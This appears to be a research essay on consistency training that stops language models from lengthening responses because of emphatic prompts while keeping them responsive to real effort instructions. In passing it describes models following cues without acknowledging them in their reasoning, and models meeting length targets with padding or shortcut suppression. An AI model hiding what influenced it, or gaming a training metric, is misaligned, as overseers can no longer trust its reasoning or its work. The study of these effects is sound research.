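|---|---|---|
| Emphasis, target 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Both, target 900 | 152,100 | 0 |
| Plain, target 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction, target 900 | 160,000 | 400 |
| Total | 312,500 | 800 |

If training left out the combined version, a model could learn another shortcut: treating every emphatic prompt as a plain one, with lengths of 400, 400, 900 and 400. It would meet the first three targets exactly but ignore "check every step" whenever capitals appeared.

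The targets also have to come from the original model. If the trainer instead measured the combined version's target on the model being trained, the blanket model would miss by only 10 tokens (510 against 500) and the selective model by 20 (900 against 880), so this term would favour the wrong model. BCT avoids this by fixing its targets in advance. RMCT measures its reference during training, so it would need the optional anchor reward of Imran and colleagues.

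Some of the instructions, such as "Answer briefly", should ask for less work. Otherwise the model could learn that any calmly worded sentence after a question calls for a long response. The emphasis should also appear in several positions, because Gupta and colleagues found that most methods were much less effective against cues in positions not covered in training.

### A precedent for a two-part objective

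In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to treat matched topics from opposite political sides alike. They used two rewards because a model rewarded only for balanced framing could hedge on everything, and one rewarded only for substantive help could argue uncritically for whichever side the prompt favoured.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with both rewards, using about 500 prompts for each. They multiplied the reward for balance by a separate helpfulness score, so a useless response earned nothing no matter how even its tone was. According to a judge model not used in training, Qwen3-14B's balance score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%.

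Uniform hedging resembles blanket suppression because both achieve consistency by giving up something useful. The comparison is loose, since Phan and colleagues used judges to reward good responses directly, whereas the four-version design copies the original model's response to the instruction. But the comparison supports the general approach of adding a second requirement that the unwanted solution cannot meet.

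### Would selectivity be easier for effort than for answers?

The main reason for doubt is that correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. There are two reasons to expect a better result for effort.

A model can tell emphasis, such as "THIS IS EXTREMELY IMPORTANT!!!", from a request for effort, such as "check every step", by the wording, without knowing the answer. A hint such as "I believe the answer is B" reads the same whether B is right or wrong, so the model has to evaluate the answer itself to know whether the hint is useful.

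The training objective also differs. Ignoring the hint minimised the loss in the hint experiments, but a model that ignores the instruction has a high loss on the four versions. BCT targets that took account of whether the hint was correct still failed to make the model selective, but some of them depended on an answer that the model couldn't see, whereas an effort instruction is visible in the prompt.

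Training a model to ignore one cue can also weaken the influence of text that looks quite different. When Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to ignore suggested answers, misleading black squares also lost much of their influence. Similar generalisation would be welcome for new kinds of emphasis, but it could also make models less likely to follow instructions, as it did in the models that Tang and Khanna trained. Adding harmless system prompts to the training data and using new targets restored most of the lost compliance, which is some evidence for including instructed versions.

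Phrases that combine emphasis with an instruction are a particular risk. Real prompts often use emphatic words to mark instructions, as in "IMPORTANT: check every step", and a model that learned to discount whatever follows "IMPORTANT" would lose the instruction. The capitals in "Do NOT round the intermediate values" also serve a purpose, which is to stop a reader from missing the negation. A model trained to disregard capitals might miss it more often.

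Emphasis and instructions might also lengthen responses through the same internal mechanism. Training that weakened it would then reduce both effects, even though the model could tell emphasis from instructions. Nobody appears to have looked for such a mechanism.

The difference in wording still makes selectivity more likely for effort than it was for hints, provided that the training data include many kinds of instruction, some in the same sentence as the emphasis. Training only on plain and emphatic questions might or might not produce selectivity.

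### BCT copies length along with wording

BCT needs little adaptation. The trainer samples a response to the plain question and uses it as the target for the emphatic one. Similarly, a response to the calm instruction is the target for the combined version. The trainer can also use each response as the target for its own calm prompt, which helps keep the model's behaviour on calm prompts unchanged.

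A model trained with BCT easily picks up the level of effort in its targets, as Han and colleagues found by accident. Some of their targets for GPT-OSS-20B had no reasoning block, typically because the response had reached the token limit before giving an answer. Training on these targets made the model skip reasoning, and its performance collapsed. Han and colleagues then filtered the data, reducing it from 14,222 pairs to 12,266.

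For effort, such a filter would itself bias the targets toward shorter responses, especially for hard questions, because the responses that reach the limit are the longest. Raising the limit is a better remedy and may add few tokens on average. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved the results on 197 of 512 questions and harmed none. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 left almost every answer unchanged and increased average use by only 2.9 tokens.

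BCT's training data also takes little compute to generate, because one response can serve many wordings of a cue. For two of their models, Han and colleagues made all 14,222 pairs from 4,998 responses. They generated each response by choosing the most probable token at every step. Ordinary sampling would suit effort better, because the targets would reflect how much the original model's response length varies.

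BCT tends to suppress mentions of a cue. This matters less for effort than for sycophancy, because counting tokens and tool calls can reveal extra work even when the model doesn't mention the cue that caused it.

### ACT misses many emphatic prompts

ACT compares activations only over the text that the two prompts share at the end, so the order of the additions matters:

| Emphatic prompt | What ACT can match |
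|---|---|
| Emphasis, then question, then instruction | The question, the instruction and the closing tokens |
| Question, then emphasis, then instruction | The instruction and the closing tokens |
| Question, then instruction, then emphasis | The closing tokens |
| Question and instruction typed in capitals | Probably little more than the closing tokens |

The first two orders look promising for selectivity, because ACT would train the model to process "check every step" just as it does in the calm prompt. The last two leave ACT little to train on. Dropping the suffix rule is not a simple fix, because it made training unstable for Irpan and colleagues. Matching each capitalised word with its lower-case counterpart might help, though the two often have different numbers of tokens.

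ACT may be better suited to training whether a model reasons at all than how long it reasons. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 used no reasoning tokens on a set of forced-choice questions at the two lowest effort settings. It reasoned on 3.3% of prompts at the high setting and 21.8% at the maximum. If the model's state at the end of the prompt largely determines whether it reasons, ACT could act on that choice directly. Only Anthropic could try this on Claude, because ACT needs access to the model's activations.

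### RMCT can target length, at a price

A model either reasons before it answers or doesn't, so RMCT could use the published reward to match how often it does. Rare behaviour would be hard to match precisely, because a rate of 3.3% estimated from 128 samples has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

Matching length requires the extension to distributions that Imran and colleagues derived but did not test. In practice, a trainer could choose several thresholds *t* and add up a reward for each:

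$$r = -\sum_t \big(F_x(t) - F_{\text{ref}}(t)\big)\big(\mathbf{1}[\ell \le t] - F_x(t)\big),$$

where ℓ is the length of the response, the indicator is 1 if that length is at most *t*, and the two *F* values are the shares of emphatic and calm responses that short. Suppose 80% of responses to the plain question have at most 500 tokens, but only 40% of those to the emphatic one do. At this threshold, an emphatic response of 450 tokens earns +0.24 and one of 650 tokens earns −0.16, so training favours the shorter response. Once the shares match, the reward is zero. Thresholds that double each time, such as 250, 500 and 1,000, would give short and long tasks similar weight.

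Sampling uses the most compute. Imran and colleagues drew 128 responses per prompt, so four versions of each question would require 512 responses. At the original model's response lengths in the worked example, 64 questions would require about 25 million tokens. If every response reached their 20,480-token limit, the total would be about 670 million. BCT would need about 1.3 million sampled tokens to build 2,000 emphatic pairs from 1,000 questions.

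Matching length alone would not constrain the quality of the work, so a model could reach the right length by replacing checks with padding. The trainer could also match the number of checks, but would then need a classifier that counts them reliably.

The on-policy method, OPCT, is an intermediate option that does not require measuring length. For long reasoning, it would need a much weaker discount than Han and colleagues used for sycophancy and a token limit above their 2,048.

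It makes sense to try BCT first because it takes little compute and transfers response length automatically. RMCT would be worth the extra compute if BCT made responses too uniform or stopped the model from discussing legitimate features of the prompt.

### Which effort level to copy

The examples so far use the plain question as the reference, which assumes that 400 tokens are enough. If they aren't, training will make the model consistently use too few. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes a similar problem, in which training reinforces a model's existing faults.

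Suppose the model is right 80% of the time with 400 tokens, which it uses on plain prompts, and 90% with 600, which it uses on emphatic ones. If half of its prompts are emphatic, it averages 500 tokens and 85% accuracy. Matching the emphatic responses to the plain ones would reduce this to 400 tokens and 80%, while matching the plain responses to the emphatic ones would raise it to 600 tokens and 90%. Both options remove the emphasis effect, so the trainer has to choose between them by deciding whether five more correct answers in every hundred justify each additional 100 tokens per response.

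A low-effort reference might have drawbacks that don't appear in the accuracy score. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, lower reasoning effort made GPT-OSS models more likely to follow a cue without acknowledging it. GPT-OSS-120B did this 5 to 12 percentage points more often at medium effort than at high effort. The overall rate of cue-following barely changed, so the shorter reasoning mostly made the influence less visible. Part of the difference may come from how the judge treats longer reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change between its high and maximum settings.

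*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) reports a related problem. When the prompt asked Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to keep within a token budget, the models became less consistent across tasks, and reasoning made up a smaller share of their output. The paper suggests that models with little room to reason may rely more on cues in the context. These models were small, and asking them to compress their reasoning is different from training them to match a natural short response. Still, the result is a reason to match the lengths of the reasoning and the answer separately, because a model could otherwise reach the target total by cutting its reasoning and keeping a long answer.

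A practical procedure would run each plain question at several effort settings and find the lowest one above which accuracy or judged quality no longer improves enough to justify more effort. Responses at that setting would become the targets for both the plain and the emphatic question, with the model at its default setting. This would change the model's default effort as well as its response to emphasis, so the plain question's target would no longer be the length of its original response. The instructed versions would also need new targets if the new default were close to the instructed effort.

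When the model's original plain response is already good enough, it is the better reference. Using it takes less work and makes any change in the results easier to interpret. An experiment should therefore start with questions where this is the case before it tries to improve the default.

### Facts about the stakes

If a prompt says that a dose goes to a patient, both prompts in the training pair should include that fact, and only the emphasis should differ. The target for "THIS DOSE GOES TO A PATIENT!!!" then comes from the prompt that says "This dose goes to a patient." If only the wrapped prompt included the fact, training would teach the model to ignore it. With the fact in both prompts, the pair puts no direct pressure on how the model responds to it.

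In real messages, tone can be difficult to separate from content. *Under Pressure* (2026) tests emotional wording in follow-up messages to small language models. Its urgent message tells the model that a system is down, that the delay is hurting users, and that it should ship something that works on the visible inputs. The first is a fact, the second is a reason for speed, and the third is an instruction that lowers the standard of work. A calm version should keep all three and change only the tone.

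Another of its messages tells the model that the whole team, including senior leaders, is watching and will judge it by what it delivers next. This contains no instruction and might only be pressure, but a demonstration to senior staff could also justify an extra check. The safest course is to leave such sentences out of the training pairs and measure whether their effect changes. To include them, the developer would have to decide as a matter of policy whose claims deserve extra work, because no consistency method provides a way to determine that.

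When a fact appears in both prompts, consistency training preserves the model's existing response to it, including any mistakes. If the original model calculates a patient's dose no more carefully than it does a textbook exercise, the training will not correct that. The developer would need examples or rewards that teach the model when the stakes justify more work.

### Tests that would settle the question

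If the original model has an emphasis effect on the test questions, the trained model should face prompts that differ from its training data in several ways:

| Held-out test | Result that would count as success |
|---|---|
| New emphatic phrases, positions and amounts of punctuation | Same effort as on the calm prompt |
| Emotion spread through the question | No extra work unless it improves the answer |
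| New instructions to do more or less work | Same effect as before training |
| Emphasis and instruction in one phrase | Same effort as for the calm instruction |
| Different reasoning-effort settings | Same differences between settings as before |
| Easy and hard questions | Hard questions still receive more work |
| Facts about the stakes | No unplanned change in their effect |
| Other instructions, such as a ban on commas | Same compliance as before |

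The strength of the emphasis should vary, because a model might ignore one exclamation mark and still respond to ten. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) provides a template by varying the number of punctuation marks added to a prompt and the degree of politeness or rudeness. Adding more punctuation most clearly affected the consistency of the generated text and internal activations, while measures of confidence hardly changed.

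*TEMPER* (2026) uses a trained model to rewrite problems in an emotional style, so that deleting a sentence would not remove the emotion. A classifier recognised anger in 98% of the trained model's rewrites, but in only 18.6% of those Llama 3.1 8B produced with ordinary prompting. On maths problems whose content survived the rewriting, the accuracy of reasoning models fell by 4.5 to 11.4 points, with larger drops for stronger emotion. Such rewrites may be harder to understand, which would justify some extra reasoning, so this test should compare accuracy as well as length.

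The test on easy and hard questions checks whether the model gives every question the same amount of work. In *GIM*, average token use grew roughly exponentially with measured difficulty. A trainer could plot the logarithm of response length against difficulty before and after training. A flatter line after training would mean that the model's response length varied less with difficulty, even if its average length had not changed.

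Success on the effort settings should be judged relative to the size of each model's original effect. *HireWatch* (2026), a test of compliance with US employment law, found that moving from low to high effort raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average reasoning from 2,058 tokens to 4,295 under one form of pressure. Qwen3 235B's average rose only from 4,452 to 4,933. Reducing that increase by 100 tokens would remove about 4% of it for Gemini but 21% for Qwen.

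Gupta and colleagues' selectivity rule needs a similar adjustment. Applied to tokens, it would allow the instruction effect to fall by up to half as much as the emphasis effect. In the worked example, the instruction effect could lose up to 90 of its 500 tokens, or 18%. A stricter standard would require training to remove at least half of the emphasis effect and keep at least 90% of the instruction effect.

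Measuring such small changes takes many samples. If response lengths to the same question have a standard deviation of 300 tokens, then with 128 samples per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 38 tokens. Averaging over 64 questions reduces this to about 5, enough to detect a remaining emphasis effect of 20 tokens. Eight samples for each of 1,000 questions would give about the same precision with a similar number of responses and cover a much greater variety of tasks.

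The most informative experiment would train one copy of a model on plain and emphatic questions only, another on all four versions, and a third, as a self-training control, on its own responses to the calm prompts. If only the four-version model kept the instruction effect, that would show that the added pairs preserved it. If the first copy kept it too, the difference in wording would be enough to preserve it without the added pairs. If both lost it, suppression would have spread despite the added targets, and a reward that directly penalises unhelpful work would be the better next approach.
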